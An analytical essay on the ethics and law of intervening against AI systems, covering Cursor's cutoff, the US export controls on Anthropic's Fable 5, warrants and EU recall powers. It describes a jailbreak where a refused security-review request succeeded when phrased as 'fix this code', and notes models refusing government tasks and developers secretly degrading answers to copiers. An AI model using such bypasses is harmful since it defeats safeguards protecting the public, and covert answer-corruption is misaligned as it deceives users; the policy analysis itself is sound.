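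The owner in *Bird* had deliberately put up no warning, and this counted heavily against him. Eight years earlier, in *Ilott v. Wilkes*, an English court had rejected the claim of a trespasser who knew there were spring guns in the wood he entered. A developer could likewise warn copiers that it may alter their answers, and the September advisory has arguably warned the Chinese companies already. A warning mostly answers the copier's complaint, because the copier knows what it is doing and can stop. It doesn't help a student who doesn't know that the software has flagged their account, or an engineer who can't find out which models learned from corrupted answers.

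Corrupting the answers a rival copies is in one way worse than setting a spring gun in a farmhouse, because the harm can spread to people who never took anything. Similarly, a shopkeeper who knows that a thief resells his flour may not contaminate it, however much the thief deserves to lose the business. Other people will eat the bread, and they would not accept the thief's guilt as an excuse for the shopkeeper.

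Secretly giving false answers is very hard to justify. False answers would do the least harm on topics no honest customer needs help with, such as the steps for making a nerve agent, but the developer could refuse those requests instead. Secretly giving weaker answers to a confirmed copier is easier to justify if it is brief, for example while investigators trace a network of accounts that would disappear if its operators knew about the investigation. Once the investigation ends, the developer can close the accounts or limit them openly.

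### OpenAI and Cursor

Refusing service raises none of these problems about deception. Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several developers. SpaceX, which also owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion and completed the purchase in August, according to Shah and Kalia of Reuters. On August 28, OpenAI announced that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on November 12 and would not provide its forthcoming model, Astra, at all.

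OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. It said that after Musk bought Twitter, Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. That admission is better evidence than a guess about a customer's intentions. But OpenAI gave Cursor the longest notice their contract allowed, about eleven weeks, which suggests it was worried about future breaches rather than an immediate danger.

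The refusal counts as an intervention only if OpenAI meant to weaken Cursor, not just to keep its models away from a customer it distrusted. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the withdrawal strengthens OpenAI's own coding product, Codex, so a commercial motive is at least possible.

### Whether refusing service needs a safety reason

A developer usually doesn't need a safety reason to refuse service. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the models' system card, argues that Anthropic may legitimately stop others from using Fable to build frontier models even if its reasons are partly competitive. It criticises Anthropic only for hiding the restriction. Refusing seems legitimate in the ordinary case because it leaves the rival no worse off than if the developer had never made the model. The rival can still build its own or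 buy from someone else.

Robert Nozick, a strong defender of property rights, discusses the limits of this reasoning in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thinks nobody may take over the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever they like, since others could have drunk from it. But in his view, a researcher who invents a drug may refuse to sell it, because the drug wouldn't exist without the researcher. An AI developer looks more like the researcher, at least on the day it releases a model.

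That comparison weakens as customers come to depend on the model. If a hospital replaced its old records system because a developer promised years of service, losing the model leaves it worse off than if the model had never existed, since the old system and the staff who ran it are gone. The developer helped create that dependence. If there is no substitute, the developer needs a serious reason to withdraw, and it should give the hospital time to move unless the danger is too urgent.

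American competition law has a narrow version of this idea. Companies may generally choose their customers, but in *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985) the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen and stopped offering a long-standing joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. The company had no good business reason to give up the sales. OpenAI also ended an established arrangement, but it doesn't control the market in the same way, and it has given a business reason.

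Cursor's users can switch to another developer's model, and IDC notes that they can still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly. If OpenAI had been the only supplier of capable coding models, general distrust of Cursor's new owner would have been a weak reason to cut off every programmer who used the tool. In that case, OpenAI could have kept serving them under closer monitoring and acted against SpaceX if it broke the terms.

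## Mixed motives and strategic interest

OpenAI may have cut off Cursor because it distrusted SpaceX, because it wanted programmers to use its own tool, or both. Mixed motives are normal when one party intervenes in another's AI system. The parties able to stop a powerful system are mostly the owner's rivals, suppliers and government, and many of them gain something when the owner loses. If self-interest alone made an intervention wrong, hardly anyone could justifiably stop a dangerous system.

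### Mill's drowning man

John Stuart Mill writes in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that someone who saves a person from drowning does the right thing, whether they act from duty or hope for a reward. The clergyman John Llewelyn Davies objected with the story of a tyrant whose enemy jumps into the sea to escape him. The tyrant pulls the man out to torture him. Davies thought that saving the man from drowning was not enough to make the rescue right.

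Mill replied that the tyrant has a different intention from the ordinary rescuer, not just a different motive. The tyrant intends to torture the man, and the rescue is the first step, whereas a rescuer who hopes for payment intends only to get the man ashore, and the payment is his motive. Mill concluded that a motive affects what we should think of the person, but doesn't affect whether the act is right, as long as it makes no difference to what the person does.

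Suppose two officials each order a model offline until its developer repairs a flaw. One fears an attack on hospitals, and the other enjoys humiliating the developer's chief executive. If both will restore the model once the flaw is fixed, they have the same intention, and Mill would judge their orders alike. But if the second official intends to keep the model offline until the chief executive apologises for criticising the president, the flaw is only a pretext.

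Mill's condition that the motive makes no difference to the act is harder to meet in this example than in a rescue. Pulling someone out of the water takes a minute, but an official who withdraws models has to decide which ones to include, what counts as a repair and when to return them, and a grudge could affect each decision.

### Three views of humanitarian intervention

Philosophers have debated mixed motives at length in discussing humanitarian intervention, in which a state uses force abroad to stop a government from abusing its own people. The standard example is India's intervention in East Pakistan. In March 1971, after a Bengali party won a national election, Pakistan's army began a campaign of mass killing there. Estimates of the dead range from about 300,000 to three million, and roughly ten million refugees fled to India. India armed Bengali guerrillas and later sent in its own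 army. Full-scale war began on December 3, when Pakistan bombed Indian airfields, and Pakistan's forces in the east surrendered thirteen days later. East Pakistan became Bangladesh. India had stopped the killing, but it had also split its main enemy and allowed the refugees to go home.

Traditional just war theory requires a right intention. *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), by a commission set up by the Canadian government, says that the primary purpose of an intervention must be to halt or avert human suffering. This requirement is supposed to stop states from using other people's suffering as an excuse for conquest. On a strict reading, India's 1971 intervention in East Pakistan may fail it, because India's leaders probably cared at least as much about Pakistan and the refugees as about saving Bengalis. But it would be very hard to tell the Bengalis that India should not have intervened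 for that reason.

Fernando Tesón avoids this result in *Ending Tyranny in Iraq* (2005) by using Mill's distinction. An intervener must intend to end the abuses, but its motive for doing so doesn't matter. India's intervention meets this test because India intended to drive out the army that was doing the killing. This version is weak because a state can describe its intention in whatever way suits it. Tesón argued that the 2003 invasion of Iraq was humanitarian because the United States intended to overthrow a tyrant. The political theorist Terry Nardin replied that changing a regime is a different project from rescuing people from a massacre.

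A second view is that only the grounds for an act and its effects matter. Tesón came close to it in his earlier book *Humanitarian Intervention* (1988), where the test was whether the intervention had ended the abuses. The view is appealing because people in danger mostly care about whether anyone saves them. But effects are known only afterwards, and a good result can be luck. Suppose an official has a model withdrawn as a favour to a friend at a rival company, and engineers later discover that the model had a catastrophic flaw. The public is safer, but when the official acted, he had no justification he could have given the users who lost the model. So the grounds have to include what the intervener knew at the time.

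The third view treats motives as evidence of what an intervener will do next. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Michael Walzer calls India's invasion a humanitarian intervention because its various motives all led India to do what the Bengalis themselves wanted. He also points out that the Indians left quickly and imposed no political controls on Bangladesh. He is more critical of the American war against Spain in Cuba in 1898, which ended Spanish brutality but left the United States claiming a right to intervene in Cuban affairs. Similarly, Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia ended the Khmer Rouge's mass murders in January 1979, but Vietnamese troops stayed for ten years.

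In *Humanitarian Intervention and the Responsibility to Protect* (2010), James Pattison gives most weight to an intervener's likely effectiveness. On this view, a humanitarian intention is valuable largely because a state that has one is more likely to succeed. Self-interest can also help. India had a strong interest in completing its 1971 intervention in East Pakistan because about ten million refugees had fled from there to India. The United States had little at stake in Somalia and decided to withdraw soon after eighteen of its soldiers died in a battle there in 1993.

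The third view is the most useful for AI because it explains why motives matter without requiring them to be pure. It also avoids the problem that a government may have no single motive. An order can have support from a finance minister worried about banks, a spy agency worried about foreign access and a defence minister with a grudge. Outsiders can still examine which systems the government chose, what it did to them and when it stopped.

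### Why the Pentagon called Anthropic a supply-chain risk

The US government and Anthropic were in a bitter dispute before Fable 5 came out. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic agree to "any lawful use" of its models by the military, according to Prospect's *Trump's Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026). Anthropic wanted the contract to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said he would rather not work with Hegseth's department if the work would undermine democratic values.

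When the talks failed, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told the rest of the government to stop using its models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) explains that the designation kept Anthropic's models out of the armed forces and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, with mixed results so far.

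The Pentagon's demand has a reasonable defence. Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and a private supplier that adds its own restrictions takes some of that decision away from them. A commander also can't base plans on software whose owner might object to how it is used. Both are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier.

They are much weaker reasons for the designation. Prospect notes that it had never before been applied to a US company and is usually reserved for firms like Huawei, whose equipment officials fear may help China to spy. Anthropic, by contrast, had openly refused a contract term. A government that only wanted a more flexible supplier could have let the contract go. The designation also put pressure on other companies to drop Anthropic, which is why critics saw it as retaliation. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*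 (Noble and McSherry, 2026), from the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, calls the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst.

Relations then improved for a while. After Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April, it worked with security agencies on Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own software. Herrera and Nolan report that the administration approved access for 111 organisations, many of them abroad. This cooperation is some evidence that officials were not simply looking for a chance to hurt the company.

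Trust broke down again when Anthropic told officials that it had added about 50 more organisations. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. A source close to the company says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

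Two days later, on a call with White House officials about something else, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned that Amazon's researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Herrera and Nolan base this account on sources familiar with Amazon. *The Once and Future Fable 3*, a blog post critical of the government, cites a conflicting Financial Times report that Jassy discussed only broader concerns about AI. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

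The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes it as an "is informed" notice, meaning a notice that a particular company now needs a licence for a particular export. US rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

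On June 26 the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to approved organisations and to its own foreign staff, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

### What the two sides dispute

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side on social media, as summarised in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that Amodei refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the government had then acted reluctantly, and he denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export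 controls on Anthropic* cites Politico's reporting that officials thought Amazon's findings were "proof" of a national security problem.

Anthropic, which considered the flaws minor, said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a bypass. The technique was to ask the model to read some code and fix it.

The most detailed outside description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read it at Anthropic's request and wrote Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Amazon's researchers asked Fable to review code for security issues, using some code with known flaws and some with flaws they had planted. Fable refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. They then turned its answers into scripts that test whether the repairs work, in several steps done partly by hand. Moussouris thinks defenders need this from a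 model, and that blocking it would only make the model worse at defence.

| Question | The government's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| What did Amazon find? | A jailbreak that opened up dangerous abilities of Mythos | A way to have ordinary code repaired, with no ability unique to Mythos |
| How much warning did Anthropic get? | Officials spent hours asking it to cooperate | A call at 1 p.m. gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models |
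| Did Anthropic refuse to help? | Yes, Amodei would neither fix the flaw nor withdraw Fable | It explained that the bypass was narrow and that other models could do the same |
| Was China a reason? | Officials had threatened controls weeks earlier over an entity tied to the Communist Party | It had already cut off a telecommunications company when asked, and bars users in China |

Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports the White House's claim about the earlier threat. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company. *The Once and Future Fable 3* cites The Verge's conclusion that the suspicion came from confusion with the incident weeks before.

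Anthropic's own later tests mostly support its position on the technical question. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company admits that in one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, a fact its first statement left out. But it says that all eight other models it tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. These tests aren't independent, but outsiders can use most of the same models and could expose a false claim fairly easily.

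Moussouris had no official stake in the outcome, though Anthropic chose her as a reviewer. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. The letter is good evidence of how much defenders value these models but weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because Moussouris says her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's paper. Kahn also explains how an attacker might use the technique. Fable has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so comparing the old and new code can reveal where the flaw was.

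### Did the government treat equal risks alike?

A government that singles out one company for a danger that several companies pose probably has some other reason for its choice. Whether the US government did this depends on what counts as the danger. If the danger is what Fable did in Amazon's tests, the government clearly treated Anthropic differently, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws and stayed on sale.

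The government replies that the danger lay in the capabilities Fable's safeguards were holding back. An official told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar set by Mythos, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the government first. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model. It is reasonable to worry more about a small gap in a more dangerous model's safeguards than about a similar gap in a less dangerous model's, even if neither has led to harm.

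This reply depends on the evidence that Amazon's technique could unlock capabilities in Fable that other models lack. *The Once and Future Fable 3* suggests an experiment that would have settled the matter. Testers would take real software with an unrepaired flaw that Mythos can exploit but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 can't. Without knowing where the flaw is, they would try to exploit it with Fable, using Amazon's technique. If Fable did no better than the other models, the technique would not have unlocked any special capability. No such result had been made public when the government issued its order.

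In late June, the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 because of what the model could do. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the Pentagon, so the request supports the government's claim to consistency. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed but objected that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

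Critics can point out that OpenAI got a request while Anthropic got an order, although if Sacks is right, Anthropic also got a request first and turned it down. Timing is a bigger difference, since OpenAI could plan a limited launch while Anthropic had to withdraw a product people were already using. Officials may simply have learned from the first case to speak up earlier. The request to OpenAI also came two weeks after the order, when the government was already facing accusations of bias, so it is weaker evidence of even-handedness than a similar request in May would have been.

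### Did the order fit the stated danger?

The order was poorly matched to the risk of a jailbreak in two ways. It restricted people by nationality, although Americans could misuse a jailbreak just as easily. It also covered Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use and which had fewer safeguards to bypass. *The Once and Future Fable 3* argues that even a real jailbreak in Fable would not have justified taking Mythos away from the defenders in Project Glasswing. Hindustan Times adds that the order locked out Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the bodies best able to test whether the jailbreak was serious.

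Officials could answer that they had to use existing law. No statute let them recall an unsafe model, but they could issue export controls within hours. *The Once and Future Fable 3* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials intended the order to force Anthropic to take the model down completely. If they wanted a total shutdown and could get one only by restricting foreigners, the order's odd focus on foreigners was a means to that end and not a sign of prejudice.

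The inclusion of Mythos makes more sense as a response to foreign access. A government that has just learned about 50 unapproved additions to an access list, one of them possibly linked to China, has a reason to want a licence requirement. But foreign access is a different danger from the jailbreak, and the government could have taken the milder step of freezing the list at the 111 organisations it had already approved, since Anthropic had reportedly cut off the Korean company quickly when asked.

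An intervener with two reasons can also switch to one when the other is criticised. If the jailbreak looks trivial, the government can say the order was about China, or the reverse if the China concern looks doubtful. The letter didn't specify the concern, so nobody could hold the government to either reason. A written reason, given to the owner at the time, would have made it much easier to judge whether the order fit its purpose. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. Such a review might have forced the department to explain the purpose of each part of the order to other officials.

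### Did it end when the danger did?

Walzer trusts India's intervention in Bangladesh partly because India left quickly. The US government also did fairly well by this measure. It let Anthropic's models return within three weeks, after the company had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, government testers examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. A government bent on destroying the company could have kept finding new faults, especially since no developer knows how to make a model impossible to jailbreak.

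The repair partly answers Moussouris, who had written that the behaviour couldn't meaningfully be fixed. It also partly confirms her warning, because Anthropic says the filter now blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. If she and Anthropic are right that the technique was never dangerous, the controls ended when Anthropic had done enough to satisfy officials, not when a danger had passed.

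According to Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic would work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Anthropic also promised earlier access for government testers, dedicated staff and a large amount of computing power for joint research. These promises go well beyond repairing one flaw. They may all be good policy, and Anthropic says some of them continue earlier work. But a company whose main product is offline isn't in a good position to refuse, so its agreement is weak evidence that the terms were fair.

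Mythos came back before Fable, which doesn't show much either way. Mythos was the more dangerous model, but it went only to organisations the government had checked, whereas Fable was for everyone.

### Who gained?

Anthropic's competitors stood to gain from the controls, though no public evidence shows that any of them asked for the order. OpenAI, SpaceX and Google were competing for Anthropic's customers, and the company had recently filed to sell shares to the public. Herrera and Nolan describe the controls as an existential threat to it. However, OpenAI soon faced limits of its own.

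Officials gained power over the whole industry without passing a law. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would no longer defy the White House. Some officials also seemed to enjoy it. Hindustan Times reports that the day after the order, Hegseth boasted that he had "kicked Anthropic out" of the Pentagon three months earlier, and that Trump had once called the company "out-of-control" and "Radical Left".

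Kahn relays an Axios report that the administration viewed Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", according to a source familiar with its thinking, and that Anthropic's choice of her may have inflamed tensions. Her politics have no bearing on whether a model can exploit a flaw. If officials discounted her review because of her politics, their hostility affected how they judged the danger, which is more troubling than insults.

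Showing that an intervener benefited proves very little about its motives, because a suspicious person can find a benefit behind almost any act. For example, a commenter on *The Once and Future Fable 3* passes on a theory that the National Security Agency wanted Fable offline so that nobody would repair the flaws the agency uses for spying. The theory is possible, but the only evidence for it is that the agency would benefit. A benefit is stronger evidence of self-interest when the intervener chose a measure that increased that benefit without making anyone safer.

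### The government's best case

The government had a better case than many critics allowed. Anthropic had said that models like Mythos were too dangerous for general release. According to Hindustan Times, Senator Mark Warner said the day before the order that the head of the National Security Agency had told him Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Then Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a scandal, reported that the safeguards had failed. Officials couldn't quickly determine whether a small bypass would lead to a large one. They asked for a pause and, when they didn't get it, used the fastest tool they had. They lifted the controls after a repair.

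*The Once and Future Fable 3* calls the jailbreak claim nonsense but still says Anthropic should have taken Fable down first and argued afterwards. It says companies should get into the habit of complying, because a later request may concern a real emergency. Anthropic could fairly answer that complying would have harmed its users, but a pause of a day or two would have harmed them far less than the eighteen days of controls that followed.

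This case supports a short halt of Fable while experts checked Amazon's report. It doesn't support withholding the reasons, including Mythos in the halt, or continuing the halt for more than two weeks after other models had reproduced the results. CNA's commentators, Wang and Gewirtz, blame both sides and also complain that the government imposed major restrictions without enough explanation.

Retaliation is possible but unproven. The supply-chain designation looks more like retaliation than the June order because it directly followed Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and did more than replace the supplier. In June there was at least a plausible danger, and the government restrained a second developer soon afterwards and stopped when it got a repair. The June order may have been correct, but the earlier feud is a good reason to examine it more strictly and to have someone outside the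 feud check it.

### When a company reports a competitor's flaw

The same tests work for companies. Suppose a developer finds a jailbreak in a rival's model a day after launch and tells the government. We can check whether the developer treats equal risks alike by asking whether it tried the same prompts on its own models and reported those results too. If it reports only that the rival's model gave dangerous answers, the report can be true and still badly mislead an official who doesn't know that every other model gives them too.

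Amazon seems to do fairly well on this test. It makes its own AI models, but its large stake in Anthropic gave it a strong reason not to exaggerate. Jassy reportedly told Bessent he was worried about all the leading models. Moussouris says the researchers also ran their prompts on Mythos and an Opus model, so Amazon had some basis for comparison. It isn't clear whether officials learned from Amazon that a weaker model could do the same. *The Once and Future Fable 3* suspects that the White House asked whether Fable would give out any information useful for cyberattacks, and that Amazon said yes without explaining how little this meant.

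A report is proportionate to the danger if the company tells the owner first, unless there is no time, and asks for a repair before a withdrawal. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic, although Kahn says it is unclear when the two companies first discussed the flaw. The company should also describe how serious the flaw is. Anthropic is drafting a common scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to find.

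Amazon's discovery would get a mixed score. The jailbreak is very easy to find, since anyone might think of typing "fix this code". But if Anthropic's tests are right, it gives an attacker almost nothing that other models don't, and turning the answers into test scripts took several manual steps. A scale like this makes selective reporting easier to spot, because a company that calls a rival's flaw urgent has to give its own similar flaw the same score. However, the companies writing the scale will also be judged by it, so they have a reason to set the threshold for a serious jailbreak too high.

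Once the owner has repaired the flaw, anyone who reported it in good faith should be willing to confirm the repair to the same officials. Amazon helped Anthropic and the government review the evidence, which suggests that it wanted the problem solved. A competitor that keeps quiet about the repair, or raises a new complaint each time one is settled, is probably more interested in keeping the product off the market than in getting it fixed.

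Officials have reason to check a report from a company that stands to gain from it, but not to ignore it. Rivals often have the skill to find flaws that the owner has missed, so an official who dismissed every self-interested warning would lose some of the best ones. The calls that five other companies made to officials in June would count as independent confirmation only if those companies had tested Fable themselves. If they had merely heard about Amazon's results, their calls added no new evidence.

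## Who should authorise, review and pay for an intervention

When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June, nobody outside the executive branch had to agree that the model was dangerous. The Commerce Department didn't have to describe its evidence to Anthropic, set an end date or compensate anyone who lost service. Without these protections, the people harmed by an intervention can't tell whether it was right, even if it was, and they have no reason to trust the next one.

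An accountable intervener needs approval from somebody who neither gains from the act nor answers to the intervener. This guards against self-interest and against the honest overconfidence behind the unilateralist's curse. The approving body has to see the evidence itself, and the system's owner should see it as soon as that is safe. A time limit ends a mistaken halt without requiring any official to admit an error. Somebody should later check whether the threat was real, even if the intervention is over. Anyone the intervener wrongly harmed should get compensation.

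More forceful interventions should have to meet more of these demands. A company that closes a suspicious account needs a way to hear complaints, whereas a government that wants to wipe a server should have to meet all of the demands.

### Court warrants

In early 2021 several hacking groups broke into thousands of Microsoft Exchange email servers and left behind web shells, small pieces of code that let them return and control the machine. Microsoft and US agencies published warnings and detection tools, and many owners cleaned their servers, but hundreds of web shells remained at the end of March. The Justice Department (2021) announced in April that a court had authorised the FBI to remove one group's web shells from private computers in the United States. The FBI copied each web shell, then sent a command through it that made the server delete the web shell.

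The FBI didn't tell the owners beforehand or ask for their consent, as TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers* points out. It emailed them afterwards or asked their internet providers to notify them. The operation still wasn't unilateral as defined here, because a court had approved it. It was also narrow, in that the FBI didn't patch the servers or look for other malware, so the owners remained exposed until they did that themselves. Welchia had also deleted malicious code from strangers' machines, but it spread from machine to machine, and its scanning traffic overloaded networks.

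In August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized internet domains belonging to two Chinese hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. QScan infected home routers, security cameras and similar devices, and QTRouter used them to hide where attacks came from. According to The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools*, both programs had the domains written into their code and could not communicate without them, so seizing the domains stopped both. The infected devices were in more than 130 countries. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *Chinese-backed hackers targeted NASA, Fed, Justice Department, Senate* that the government took three domains. This was much less intrusive than entering thousands of strangers' routers. The Justice Department (2026) used the same method in October against two more tools, Microscan and FishHub.

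A similar order could cut off an AI agent from the server that gives it instructions. The government would have to persuade an independent judge with a sworn statement of its evidence. The judge uses a standard U.S. District Court form, the *Warrant to Seize Property Subject to Forfeiture*, to confirm probable cause and give officers at most 14 days to act. That deadline applies only to the seizure and doesn't limit how long the government keeps the property. Courts often unseal the evidence afterwards. In one earlier case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia also approved a public notice on the seized websites that named the court that issued the warrant.

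The main weakness of a warrant is that the judge hears only one side. A judge who knows little about networks may not notice that a command could damage the servers it is meant to clean, and their owner isn't there to say so. The other side may never appear. China rejects the allegations about QScan and QTRouter, according to The Korea Times' *US disrupts platforms allegedly used by Chinese hackers* (2026), but the Nanjing company that allegedly ran them is unlikely to contest the evidence in a Californian court.

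A warrant also requires a link to a crime. It could authorise action against the server that attacked Perplexity, because stealing credentials is illegal, but not against a laboratory that is lawfully training a model which might escape. A warrant also gives little help to an owner whose machine stops working after the FBI accesses it. The owner can sue the government, but US law bars many such claims over officials' discretionary choices.

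### Regulators in Europe and the United States

Regulators can act against a system that breaks no criminal law. Under the European Union's AI Act (2024), the European Commission has been able to enforce rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones, whose failures could do harm across the EU. The Commission can demand documents, test a model or have independent experts test it, and have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Act calls these measures requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

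The US government had no comparable statute in June, so it used export controls. The two sets of powers differ most in what the owner can do about a mistake.

| | European Commission | US Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | A breach of the Act's duties, or a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk after an evaluation | A national security or foreign policy concern about an export |
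| Hearing | At least ten working days to respond; in urgent cases, a hearing as soon as possible afterwards | None required before a notice to a single company |
| Reasons | The exact grounds, in writing | The item and the licence requirement, but not necessarily the evidence |
| Appeal | The EU's courts, which can suspend the measure | Reconsideration inside the department; courts hear only limited claims |

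Courts have a limited role in US export controls because Congress exempted them from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or goes beyond the statute, but it is much harder to argue that officials misjudged the danger, which was Anthropic's complaint.

If the Commission had acted against Fable 5 under its new powers, it would have had to state its objection. Anthropic could then have replied with the comparison it published weeks later, in which other models produced the same demonstration. The Commission might still have disagreed, but it would have had to explain its reasons to a court.

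The European procedure has its own faults. The Commission both investigates and decides, so nobody independent approves a recall in advance. A panel of scientists can warn the Commission about a model but can't stop the Commission from acting. The Commission also wants European developers to succeed, and withdrawing an American model would help them, so the Commission can have mixed motives too. Owners can claim compensation only for a sufficiently serious breach of EU law, which leaves out many honest mistakes. A recall in Europe also doesn't stop anyone from running the same model elsewhere.

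In September 2025 US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to submit their most advanced models to Energy Department tests before release, and would fine those that refused at least $1 million a day. Testing a model before release disrupts users less than recalling it, because nobody relies on it yet. But tests can't find every flaw, and the bill focuses on entry to the market rather than on how officials should handle dangers that appear later.

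US food law has a better model for that problem. A 2011 statute normally requires the Food and Drug Administration to give a company the chance to recall dangerous food voluntarily. If the company refuses, the agency can order it to stop distributing the food, but must offer it a hearing within two days. A similar law for AI would have let the government take Fable 5 offline just as fast in June, but officials would have had to defend Amazon's findings by June 14.

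### The rulings on Anthropic's designation

Courts can also examine an intervention after it has begun. Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply-chain risk in two courts because the government had relied on two different statutes. On August 27, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for the company, finding that one designation was invalid under its statute and unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public comments on AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Her permanent injunction against that designation is still in force.

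On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Claude had refused tasks from government users and that Anthropic could enforce its contract terms by training the model. He concluded that the Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". He rejected the retaliation claim because he thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic over an essential contract term, not its opinions. He also found the procedure fair because the Pentagon had promptly given Anthropic its reasons and a chance to contest them.

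Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress passed the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with a US company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. The majority did not require a sign of hostility. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) concludes that the government could now use the law against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

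The majority's worry is a better reason to change suppliers than to impose the designation, and the evidence for that worry was rather general. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The same is true of nearly every developer that supplies a model, so this test does little to separate dangerous suppliers from ordinary ones.

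Seventeen former security officials have asked the court to reconsider, in a brief summarised in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They point out that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the designation four days before he issued the formal finding, which they see as a sign that he decided first and looked for reasons later. Many of them served in Democratic administrations, so they aren't neutral, but readers can check the dates independently.

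Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. It complained that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample for such a prediction. The appeals court upheld the designation, which still binds defence contractors for now.

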